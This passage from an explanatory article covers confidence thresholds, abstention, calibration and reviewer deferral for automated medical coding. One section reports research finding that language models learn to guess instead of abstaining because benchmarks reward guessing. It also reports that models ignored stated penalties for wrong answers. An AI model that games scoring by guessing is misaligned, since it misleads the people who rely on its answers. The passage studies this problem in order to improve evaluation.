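The cheapest rows in the table are close to the thresholds the formula gives, 0.945 for the expensive errors and 0.87 for the cheap ones. The table also shows why a target for the selective risk is a poor substitute for the formula. An office that wanted fewer than 5 percent of its automatic codes to be wrong could choose a threshold of 0.80 and easily meet the target. But 15 of the last 100 records added by lowering the threshold to 0.80 would be wrong. Those errors would cost $3,000, while reviewing the 100 records would cost $1,100. The overall error rate stays low because it includes the easy records, which the software would have coded even at a higher threshold.

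The curve depends only on how the scores rank the records. Halving every score would leave the curve unchanged, but a threshold of 0.945 would then send every record to review. An office that has measured the curve on its own records can therefore pick the cheapest row without knowing how the scores correspond to probabilities.

### Tests that reward guessing

A test can build the same threshold into its marking. It gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A test-taker who is right with probability p can expect:

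p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 9 points at 0.9 and about 17 at 0.945.

On the ten records in the earlier example, F1 was higher when the software coded everything. Scoring with t = 0.80, where a correct code earns 1 point and a wrong code loses 4, reverses that ranking. The software scores a total of 1 point if it codes only the six records above its threshold (five right, one wrong) and −5 if it codes all ten.

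*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models learn to guess because ordinary tests reward it. When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" earns nothing, while any guess has some chance of a point. A model that abstains when uncertain will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers who want to top the rankings will end up with models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. The paper recommends that established benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the confidence threshold in the instructions, as some school exams do.

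The general test's thresholds are deliberately arbitrary, because the harm of an error depends on the application and nobody could agree on one figure for general use. A hospital's billing office knows its application, so it has less reason to pick an arbitrary threshold.

Medical coding benchmarks mostly use F1, which also rewards guessing. F1 is twice the number of correct codes divided by the sum of the codes assigned and the codes in the reference standard. Assigning one more code adds 1 to the denominator and, if the code is correct, 2 to the numerator, so it raises F1 on average whenever the code's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. The best systems on the full code list have a micro-F1 of about 0.6. A developer trying to raise that figure should therefore assign any code with a better than 30 percent chance of being correct, while the billing office in the example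 wants 94.5 percent.

Changing how a test is scored does not by itself make models abstain sensibly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decline to answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of answers wrong.

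Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on trivia questions with the threshold stated in the prompt. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Larger models do respond to the threshold, though imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in one model, a one-point increase in confidence offset only about two-thirds of a one-point increase in the threshold. Moon also reports a later study by Kalai and colleagues, in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would still have scored better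 by abstaining on every question.

These results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, who want developers to train models under the new marking, because none of these models is known to have been trained that way. Mohamadi and colleagues tried such training with a small model on competition mathematics, taking away points for wrong answers. With a penalty of 10, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.91, the share of wrong answers fell from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, and the model abstained on 34 percent of problems. The method has limits that matter for coding. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20, close to the 17 implied by the billing office's threshold, made an even smaller model stop answering altogether. Mohamadi and colleagues also needed a separate model for each penalty, because a single model that took the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it.

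An office can avoid much of this by keeping the threshold outside the model, as with PLM-ICD. If the cost of an error changes, the office changes one number. With a language model, the office first needs a usable score. Moon converted the models' judgments of their own answers into probabilities on one set of questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set. This worked worse than giving the models the option to abstain.

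### Different thresholds for different codes

Costs vary between codes as well as between users. With R at $5 and h at 0.03, a minor code whose errors cost $20 needs a threshold of 0.72, and a code whose errors cost $1,000 needs 0.965. A single threshold of 0.9 would waste reviews on the first code and let through too many errors on the second.

The cost of an error also depends on what the right code was. Confusing two types of uncomplicated diabetes may matter little to a hospital's income, while coding heart failure in a patient who doesn't have it may change the DRG. For each code the software might assign, the full version of the rule multiplies the probability that each other code is correct by the cost of that mix-up, then adds up the results. The software assigns the code with the lowest total, unless a review would cost less. Nobody can fill in a cost for every pair among tens of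 thousands of codes, so in practice an office would have to sort codes into a few groups.

*SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to set a separate threshold for each category. When a single threshold limits the overall error rate, the software answers the easy categories and rejects the hard ones, which in medicine are often the most important. One example is a stage of light sleep that is hard to recognize in brain recordings but of great interest to doctors. In the SCRIB method, the user sets a maximum error rate for each category, and a search on validation data finds the thresholds that meet these limits with the fewest rejections. If exactly one category passes its threshold, the software assigns it. If several pass, the software sends the case to a person with those categories listed as candidates. On sleep recordings, chest X-rays and heart traces, error rates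 were 35 to 88 percent closer to the targets than those of other methods.

A coding office would need to check which errors these limits cover. Lin and colleagues limit errors among cases that truly belong to a category, while a user of the codes usually cares about errors among cases that received the code. For rare conditions, these two error rates differ greatly. The software in the earlier rare-code example would meet a strict limit on errors among patients without the condition, even though most of the codes it assigned were wrong.

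Separate thresholds for each category can help even when all errors cost the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds do better. If software overstates its confidence in cancer codes and understates it in diabetes codes, raising the threshold for cancer and lowering it for diabetes partly corrects for both.

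### A fixed number of reviewers

So far we have assumed that the office can buy as many reviews as it wants, but many coding departments have a fixed staff and a backlog. Chow's 1957 paper also covers this case, with the alternative aim of making as few errors as possible at a given rejection rate. If every error costs the same and reviewers are equally reliable on all records, the department minimizes errors by reviewing the records with the lowest probabilities first, until the staff run out of time.

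In the table above, a department that can review only 200 of its 1,000 records has a threshold of 0.80 and a total cost of $8,400. Another 200 reviews would cost $1,000 in staff pay and prevent $3,400 worth of wrong codes, after allowing for the reviewers' own mistakes. Beyond about 400 reviews, more staff would cost more than they saved.

When errors differ in cost, a more certain code can need review before a less certain one. A review reduces the expected cost of errors by (1 − p − h) × E, where p is the probability that the code is correct, h is the reviewer's error rate, and E is the cost of an error. With h = 0.03, the reduction is $14 for a code with p = 0.90 and E = $200, but only about $8 for one with p = 0.70 and E = $30, so the reviewer should see the more certain code first.

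Hospital records complicate the calculation because a coder who opens a note can check all its codes at once. Suppose a record has five codes, each with p = 0.96 and E = $200, and reading the note costs $5 however many codes the coder checks. Each code on its own clears the threshold of 0.945, since reviewing it would save only $2, less than the cost of reading the note. Reviewing all five would save $10, which is more than that cost, so the record should go to a coder even though every code passed. Applying the formula code by code therefore sends too few records with many codes to review.

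### When the reviewer may be wrong too

The formula uses one error rate for all reviews, but coders also find some records harder than others. The coders at the Malaysian hospital described earlier were right on 81 percent of clear discharge summaries and about 40 percent of unclear ones. If reviewers did as well, with R at $5 and E at $200, the threshold would be 0.785 for clear summaries and 0.375 for unclear ones. Software that was right half the time on unclear summaries would be more accurate than the coders, and sending the coders its most doubtful records would make the codes worse.

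Research on "learning to defer" addresses this problem by giving the software an estimate of how likely the human is to be wrong on each record. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach from Chow's work through papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In the basic version, there are several experts, which may be people or programs, and each charges a fee. For each case, the system adds each expert's fee to the expected cost of that expert's errors and picks the expert with the lowest total. If the software is a free expert and the coder charges R, this is the rule from the start of the section, with h recalculated for every record.

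To train such a system, developers need past records for which they know the right code, the software's code and the coder's code. They work out what each choice would have cost and train a model, called a router, to give the cheaper choice a higher score. Few coding departments are likely to have such data, because a department normally keeps one final code per record and does not find out whether it was right. To get the data, it would have to pay for a second, more careful coding of a large sample.

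Montreuil and colleagues add a choice of what information to give the expert. A piece of information is worth buying if it reduces the expected cost of the expert's errors by more than its price. They tested the idea on fact-checking and other tasks outside medical coding, but it fits a common step in hospital coding, where the coder asks the doctor to clarify the note. For an unclear summary, the software might have a 50 percent chance of being right and the coder 40 percent. Autocoding would then cost $100 on average and a plain review $125. If asking the doctor adds $30 to the cost of the review and cuts the coder's error rate to 5 percent, the total falls to $45, and the coder is again the better choice, provided that the doctor answers.

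### What the rule takes for granted

An office also has to set h to the coder's error rate on the records that the software withholds. Those records are harder than average, so the coder's error rate on all records will usually be too low. If h is really 0.10 on the withheld records, the threshold in the first example drops from 0.945 to 0.875.

The cost of an error can be estimated less precisely. If the office guesses $200 and the true figure is $100 or $400, the right threshold is 0.92 or 0.9575, both close to 0.945. A rough guess is no longer good enough when a review costs nearly as much as an error. Rabanser points out that the costs depend on the application and on the preferences of whoever sets them. In medical coding, people may disagree about whose costs to count. A wrong code that raises a hospital's payment costs the insurer money and benefits the hospital until somebody notices.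 A hospital that enters only its own losses will calculate a low threshold for the codes that insurers complain about. The formula doesn't determine whose costs to count, but if the hospital writes down E, an auditor can see which figure it used.

The rule also adds up the costs of errors as if the errors were unrelated. Where the software tends to repeat an error and so distorts the statistics, E should be higher than the cost of a single wrong code.

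Finally, the formula uses p, the actual chance that the code is right, but the software supplies only a score. If the office in the first example treats the score as p, it will autocode codes with a score of 0.95, expecting to lose an average of $10 on each. If only 85 percent of those codes are right, it will lose an average of $30 on each, more than the $11 cost of a review.

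## Where confidence scores come from, for one code and for a whole record

Developers can compute a confidence score in several ways. Each method misses some kinds of error, and two methods can rank the same pair of records in opposite orders.

### Six scores for a choice of three codes

Suppose the software has to choose one of three codes for a patient with heart failure: I50.21 (acute systolic), I50.23 (acute on chronic systolic, a flare-up of a long-standing weakness) or I50.31 (acute diastolic, in which the heart fills poorly). It gives each code a probability, and the three probabilities add up to 1. The table shows three invented records.

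| Record | I50.21 | I50.23 | I50.31 | Highest probability | Gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.09 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The highest probability is the simplest score and costs nothing extra to compute. The gap is the highest probability minus the second highest, so it is small when two codes are close rivals. Entropy measures how evenly the software spreads the probability over all the codes:

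entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

It is 0 when one code has all the probability and 1.58 when the three are equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence.

Record C ranks first on all three scores. Record A ranks above B on highest probability and entropy but below B on the gap, because I50.23 is a close second in record A. Neither order is better in general, so developers have to test the scores on records with known codes.

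These scores all use the same probabilities, which can mislead when a note is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the patient's swelling came from kidney failure and none of the three codes applies. The probabilities must still add up to 1, and the software might give I50.21 a probability of 0.95 because the note mentions swelling, breathlessness and furosemide. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, gave language models descriptions of problems such as migraine, along with six diagnoses that did not fit. The entropy of the models' stated probabilities would ideally have been close to its maximum of 2.58 bits, but it was only 0.7 to 1.2 bits.

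Measuring a note's distance from the training data can catch such cases. Before a network computes any probabilities, it turns each note into a long list of numbers, and similar notes get similar numbers. Developers find the center of the training notes for each code and measure how far a new note lies from the nearest center. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the training notes are scattered. The kidney patient's note would probably lie far from all three centers, so the software could withhold the code despite its probability of 0.95. Distance would not reveal the problem in record A, which may be an ordinary heart failure note that leaves the type unclear.

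Another score comes from running the software repeatedly with small random changes. In Monte Carlo dropout, each run switches off a random part of the network. Suppose the probability of I50.21 averages 0.60 in each of two records. In one record, every run gives about 0.60, which suggests the note itself is ambiguous. In the other, half the runs give 0.95 and half give 0.25, which suggests the network has not learned enough about such notes. Twenty runs take about twenty times as much computing as one. An ensemble uses several separately trained networks instead of random changes.

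Finally, developers can add "abstain" as a fourth answer during training. The network gets less credit for abstaining than for a right code, but more than for a wrong one, so it learns to abstain on the kinds of notes it often gets wrong. For record A, its output might be 0.42, 0.25 and 0.01 for the three codes and 0.32 for abstaining. The credit for abstaining depends on the cost of a review, so developers may have to retrain the network if that cost changes.

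Language models can also learn to recognize doubt in a note. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without training on the task scored 0.057 out of 1 for recognizing uncertain diagnoses in MIMIC notes, while models trained on it scored 0.594 to 0.658. A model that extracts findings accurately may still miss uncertainty. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o extracted findings from X-ray reports with 98 to 99 percent accuracy but identified only some of the findings that human readers had marked as uncertain.

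### Calibration and ranking

A score ranks well when right codes get higher scores than wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, and a score can rank well but still be badly calibrated.

Testers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the codes into bands by score, find the difference in each band between the average score and the share of correct codes, and average these differences, weighting each band by its number of codes. In the earlier example with ten records, the difference was 0.10 for the six coded records and 0.05 for the other four, so the expected calibration error is 0.08.

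The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right code scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The seven right and three wrong codes in the example form 21 pairs. The right code scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

If the software had instead scored all ten codes 0.70, its calibration would have been perfect, because seven of the ten are right. But the AUROC would have been 0.5, and the office could not have used the scores to choose which records to review.

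The most common remedy for overconfident software is temperature scaling. The software divides its raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Developers use records with known codes to find the T that makes the probabilities best fit the actual results. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the highest probability falls from 0.90 to 0.68 for record C, from 0.60 to 0.51 for A, and from 0.56 to 0.44 for B. The order is still C, A, B, so an office that could review only one of the three would choose B either way.

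PLM-ICD makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each code. With software of this kind, temperature scaling can't change the order of the scores, because a higher raw score always gives a higher probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) shows this for software that labels the pixels of an image. Temperature scaling worsened one method's calibration error from 0.035 to 0.043, but its AUROC stayed at 0.722.

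When codes share a fixed total probability, scaling can occasionally reverse the confidence ranking of two records. With T = 0.5, which would suit underconfident software, record B's score would rise to 0.76, above record A's 0.71. Rabanser expects such reversals to affect very few cases.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real rankings with a perfect one, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. In the ten-record example, the software could code seven records without an error if its ranking were perfect, but it can code only three with its actual ranking. In tests on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved the calibration of all three kinds of network but hardly improved the ranking. Ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most. Rabanser and Papernot also warn against a calibration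 method that gives all cases within a band the same score, because it removes the order within the band.

A well-calibrated score can still be nearly useless for abstention. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open language models, Qwen and Jais, on medical exam questions. Qwen assigned a probability above 0.99 to its answers on 69 percent of the English questions, but only 66 percent of those answers were right. Scaling with a single temperature for each model and language removed 82 to 93 percent of the calibration error, but the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.73. After scaling, Jais's confidence in nearly all its answers to the Arabic questions was close to its overall accuracy of 31 percent, so the scores were well calibrated but gave little indication of which answers were right. Restricting each model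 to the fifth of the questions on which it was most confident reduced Qwen's error rate in English from 44 to 10 percent, but Jais's in Arabic only from 69 to 54 percent.

An office should therefore choose the score that ranks best on its own records and then calibrate it. With better ranking, coders review fewer correct codes for each error they catch. Calibration lets the office use the cost formula to set the threshold.

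### Confidence scores for language models

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collected 27 methods for obtaining a confidence score from a language model. The methods use the probabilities of the words in the answer, the model's own statement of its confidence, or the agreement among several answers.

Language models generate text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each one. A model might generate I50.21 as the tokens "I", "50" and ".21", with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60. Their product, 0.58, is the probability of the whole code. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so many methods use an average instead. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The geometric mean here is 0.83, which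 obscures much of the uncertainty about the final digits.

Averaging token scores can still help when the model writes more than a code. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* compared several token scores on 4,497 answers from five small models. The average over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the average over the final answer alone and 0.68 for the least likely token.

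A model's confidence in the start of a code is a poor guide to its confidence in the full code, because I50.21, I50.23 and I50.31 all begin the same way. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) scored classifications of tissue images by the probability of the answer's first token, which works only if that token identifies the class. Developers of coding software can get around this problem by having the model choose from a lettered shortlist, so that one letter stands for a whole code.

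A shortlist also prevents most invented codes. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), 33 models chose primary-care codes from a search engine's results. Most of the models almost never invented a code, and 28 had an F1 above 0.8. However, the letter probabilities only compare the codes on the list, so a wrong code may still get a high probability if the search engine missed the right one.

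The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, did this with nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. The models typically rated their confidence at 90 to 100 out of 100, whether or not their answers were right. The AUROC of these ratings was between 0.51 and 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities. GPT-4o did best on both. When its token probability was above the best cut-off, 98 percent of its answers were right, compared with 66 percent below it. That cut-off rounds to 100 percent, so applying the cost formula's threshold of 0.945 to the raw probabilities would have let more wrong answers through.

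*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports the same problem when models wrote about radiology findings for patients. The models expressed high confidence in 88 percent of the answers with the most serious errors.

Sharma and colleagues compared all three kinds of score on published case reports, using six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose among seven diagnoses. Accuracy differs between the rows because each method also produced its answers differently.

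| Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 46% | 0.760 |
| Stated confidence | 54% | 0.695 |
| Agreement across eight wordings of the question | 52% | 0.694 |
| Agreement across repeated answers to one question | 77% | 0.584 |

Repeating the question gave the most accurate answers but the least useful confidence score. A model may misread a note the same way every time, so its wrong answers agree. The main tests also used a setting with little randomness, which may have made the repeated answers too similar to indicate uncertainty.

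Sharma and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.92 with their own method, in which the model invents cases for each diagnosis and a program measures which of them the real case most resembles. A simpler classifier using the same similarity measure, calibrated on labeled cases, did at least as well in a test with one of the six models. Inventing cases also takes time, and the full method needed 15 to 25 seconds per patient to compare only three to seven diagnoses. In medical coding, it would therefore be practical only for a shortlist of codes.

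A second model can also check the proposed codes. Yuan and colleagues looked up codes closely related to each proposed code and had a language model pick the one that best fitted the note. In one case it correctly changed pain in the right knee to pain in the left knee. This step raised F1 from 41.6 to 47.2 percent for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and from 24.8 to 29.4 percent for PLM-ICD. It did not help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model that already had detailed instructions. Its F1 was 55.6 percent before the check and 55.5 percent after. The test used only 120 notes, so small differences mean little.

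The verifier in that test replaced codes and did not score them. An office could instead abstain whenever the two models disagree, though this would miss errors that both models make.

The choice of method also depends on what the model's developer makes available. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini because neither gave users token probabilities at the time. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), token probabilities become less reliable after training on human feedback, which most chatbots undergo. Most of the AUROC figures above come from tests with seven possible answers or fewer. Token probabilities look like the best of the methods that need little computation, but these tests do not establish how well they rank ICD codes from a list of 72,000.

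### From single codes to whole records

A hospital bills for a whole record, so one wrong code among many can matter. If a record has 12 codes, each is right 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent, then all 12 are right in 0.98¹², or about 78 percent, of records. Under the same assumption, each code would have to be right 99.8 percent of the time for 98 percent of records to be fully right. In practice, errors probably cluster in confusing notes, so more records are free of errors. With 98 percent accuracy per code, the share of fully right records could range from 76 percent, if no record had more than one error, to 98 percent, if all the errors fell in the same records.

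To abstain on whole records, the software must combine the scores of a record's codes into one score. The obvious methods give different results, as two invented records show.

| Record | Code scores | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | four codes at 0.99, one at 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Y | five codes at 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

If the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, records X and Y each have a 53 percent chance of being fully right. X has the higher average score, but Y has a much higher lowest score. Only the product of the scores estimates the chance that the whole record is right. The product tends to be lower for records with more codes, so a threshold on it sends more of the sickest patients' records to review. That is reasonable if the office needs every code to be right, since a longer record has more chances for an error.

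The two records also require different amounts of work from the coder. With a threshold of 0.945 for each code, the software would assign four codes in record X and leave the coder one question to answer. In record Y, it would withhold all five codes.

If the software abstains on single codes instead of the whole record, it can release correct codes that would otherwise be held back. A researcher counting patients with diabetes can use a record's diabetes code even if its heart failure code is unresolved. A billing office gains less because it usually needs all the codes to determine the payment.

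Some codes also depend on each other. I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, needs a second code for the type of heart failure. If the software assigns I11.0 but withholds I50.21, the record is incomplete until a coder adds it. Abstaining on the whole record is therefore usually better for billing, though abstaining on single codes is usually better for statistics.

### Missing codes and less detailed codes

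A low confidence score can alert the office to a doubtful code the software proposed, but not to a code it left out. If the software finds four of a patient's five diagnoses and gives each a score of 0.99, the record looks safe despite the missing code. A language model produces no token probability or stated confidence for a code it omits.

PLM-ICD computes a score for every code, and a low score means the code probably does not apply. In the example at the start, Z79.84 (long-term use of oral diabetes drugs) was correct but scored only 0.22, which amounts to 78 percent confidence that the code did not apply. A score of 0.01 would have amounted to 99 percent confidence in omitting it.

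Calibrated scores can at least give a rough idea of how many codes are missing. In that example, a threshold of 0.5 left out five codes with scores of 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.12. These add up to 1.56, so one or two of the five should be correct, and two were. An office could review any record where this sum is high, even if all the assigned codes have high scores. This is harder with the full code list, because thousands of tiny scores, and the errors in them, may add up to a large total.

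A verifier that looks only at the proposed codes and their relatives will also miss many omitted codes. Yuan and colleagues calculated that even a perfect verifier would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 only from 55.6 to 66.4 percent, because many correct codes were not closely related to any proposed code. They would rather have the software propose too many codes than too few if a coder will review the list, since an extra code is easier to spot than a missing one.

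Software can also avoid a difficult choice by assigning a less detailed code. In record A, the two systolic codes have a combined probability of 0.98, so the software could assign I50.20, unspecified systolic heart failure, and almost certainly be right that the heart failure is systolic. In record B, the combined probability is only 0.78.

I50.20 is a partial answer. The next doctor can see from it that the patient has systolic heart failure, but not whether it is acute. As a secondary diagnosis, it may also bring the hospital a lower payment. Unlike an abstention, it goes into the database as a finished code, so nobody gets a prompt to add the missing detail. In ICD-10-CM, "unspecified" normally means the medical record lacks the detail. If the doctor wrote "acute" and the software assigned I50.20 because it was unsure, the code is wrong, and later users will think the doctor left the detail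 out.

A less specific code can also be for the wrong disease. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the software proposed a code for an abnormal lead level when the right code was R79.9, an unspecified abnormal finding of blood chemistry. The verifier changed the lead code to R78.9, which is less specific but still in the wrong category.

Testers should count less detailed codes separately. Counting them as right overstates the software's accuracy, and counting them as abstentions overstates how many gaps the software flags. The effect on scores can be large. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for codes that matched up to two levels above full detail, the F1 of a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 43.0 to 53.8 percent.

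### A comparison of scores on 50 codes

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested many of these scores on medical coding. They used 115,250 MIMIC-IV records, each labelled with about five of the 50 most common diagnosis codes. They trained a network for long clinical texts five times from different random starting points. For each score, they withheld the least certain records first, up to half of the total, and tracked the micro-F1 of the rest. They also tested the scores on outpatient visits in a large European city, where each visit had one of 363 codes. For these visits, they used a single network and tracked errors instead of F1.

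In the table, 0 means that the score was no better than withholding records at random, and 1 means that it was perfect.

| Score | Hospital records, about five codes each | Outpatient visits, one code each |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gap between top two | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, highest average probability | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, variance between runs | −0.04 | 0.28 |
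| Mahalanobis distance | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Best hybrid | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The hybrid scores combine a record's rank by distance with its rank by highest probability, using weights chosen on separate records. The best hybrid on the hospital records also squares the ranks, so a record that does very badly on either measure is more likely to go to review. It beat the best simple score by 0.34 to 0.26, and results varied by only about 0.01 between training runs. However, Vazhentsev and colleagues tried six hybrids, and picking the best of six makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

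Every version of Monte Carlo dropout ranked hospital records worse than chance, possibly because records with several clear diagnoses have more codes whose probabilities can vary from run to run. Withholding those records first would lower F1, which depends on the right codes that remain. This would not fully explain the −0.23 for the highest average probability, since a very similar score, the highest probability from a single run, got 0.25. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers applied dropout to this network. On the outpatient visits, Monte Carlo dropout had the best result of any simple score.

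Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, was the best simple score on hospital records but worse than chance on outpatient visits. An office therefore can't rely on a published comparison to choose a score for its own records.

Vazhentsev and colleagues then let the software abstain on single codes. The software makes 50 yes-or-no decisions per record, one for each code. If a code has probability p, the uncertainty of the decision is 1 − max(p, 1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. The researchers withheld the most uncertain decisions across all records. Accuracy, the share of the remaining decisions that were right, rose far more than when they withheld whole records. F1 was also well above the whole-record result when they withheld 10 percent of the decisions, but it fell sharply when they withheld more.

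An invented example with 100 records shows how this can happen. The software makes 5,000 decisions, but only 500 codes are correct.

| | Nothing withheld | 10% withheld | 30% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right codes assigned | 350 | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong codes assigned | 150 | 50 | 30 |
| Right codes missed | 150 | 50 | 40 |
| Correct "no" decisions | 4,350 | 4,100 | 3,380 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
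| Micro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The first 10 percent of decisions the software withholds contpain the closest calls, and many of those are errors. After that, it starts withholding correct codes with scores such as 0.8, because most of the "no" decisions have scores near zero and look more certain. The errors that remain are mostly confident ones, including omitted codes with very low scores. Accuracy keeps rising because it counts thousands of easy "no" decisions, but F1 leaves those out and falls as correct codes are withheld.

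Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the fall to poor calibration of individual codes, which caused a shared threshold to remove too many correct codes of some kinds. Using a single temperature for all codes would not fix this, because the decisions would stay in the same order. Correcting each code separately could help, because it would change how a decision about diabetes ranks against one about heart failure. Setting a separate threshold for each code would have a similar effect.

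An office should also measure coverage over the codes that a record needs, not over all yes-or-no decisions. In the invented example, withholding 10 percent of the decisions leaves coders to settle 150 of the 500 correct codes, and withholding 30 percent leaves them 410.

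## Setting a threshold on data and checking that it holds

An office can run the software on its own records, count the errors above each score, and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost, as described earlier. It can instead set a maximum error rate, such as 2 percent of automatic codes. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer a maximum error rate because the costs of errors and abstentions are often hard to specify. Their example is a self-driving car deciding when to hand control back to the driver. With either method, the office needs to know how reliable its count is.

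### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The office needs recent records that the developers did not use for training and whose correct codes it knows. It sorts the software's codes from highest to lowest confidence and calculates the running error rate down the list. The candidate threshold is the lowest one at which the error rate still meets the target. The office then tests the candidate on records, preferably later ones, that it did not use to choose the threshold.

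The table uses the 1,000 invented records from the earlier risk–coverage table, with one code each.

| Threshold | Codes assigned | Wrong codes | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit for the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 8 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 16 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 31 | 3.9% | 5.2% |

With a target error rate of 2 percent, the candidate threshold is 0.95, but the sample may have had unusually few errors by chance. If the true error rate were 2.4 percent, one sample in twenty would still have eight errors or fewer, so at the usual 95 percent confidence the office can't rule out a true rate above its target.

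### How many records proof takes

If 2 percent of the software's codes are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen codes contain no error is 0.98ⁿ. For 149 codes, that is 4.9 percent. An office that checks 149 automatic codes and finds no error can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most 2 percent are wrong. To lower that limit to 1 percent, it needs to check 299 codes and find no error. For any error-free sample, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of codes checked.

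If the office finds k errors in n codes, the upper limit is the rate r at which this sum equals 0.05:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) × rʲ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The sum is the chance of finding k or fewer errors when the true rate is r, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j codes out of n. The table gives the smallest samples that support each claim.

| Errors found | At most 5% wrong | At most 2% wrong | At most 1% wrong |
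|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

The office has to choose a row before it starts checking. If it checks 149 codes, finds an error and then extends the sample to 236, bad software gets a second chance to pass. The office should also take the codes from different records, because codes from the same confusing note tend to be wrong together.

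Software with an error rate below the permitted limit can easily fail a small test. If 1 percent of its codes are wrong, half the permitted rate, a sample of 149 codes will be free of errors 22 percent of the time. With a sample of 386 codes and up to three errors allowed, the software passes 46 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the office needs to sample more than 900 codes.

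Rare codes are hard to test this way. If the software assigns a code once in a thousand records, an office needs about 149,000 records to collect 149 examples. The office can test its automatic codes as a whole or in large groups, but it can't test most codes individually.

### Trying many thresholds on the same records

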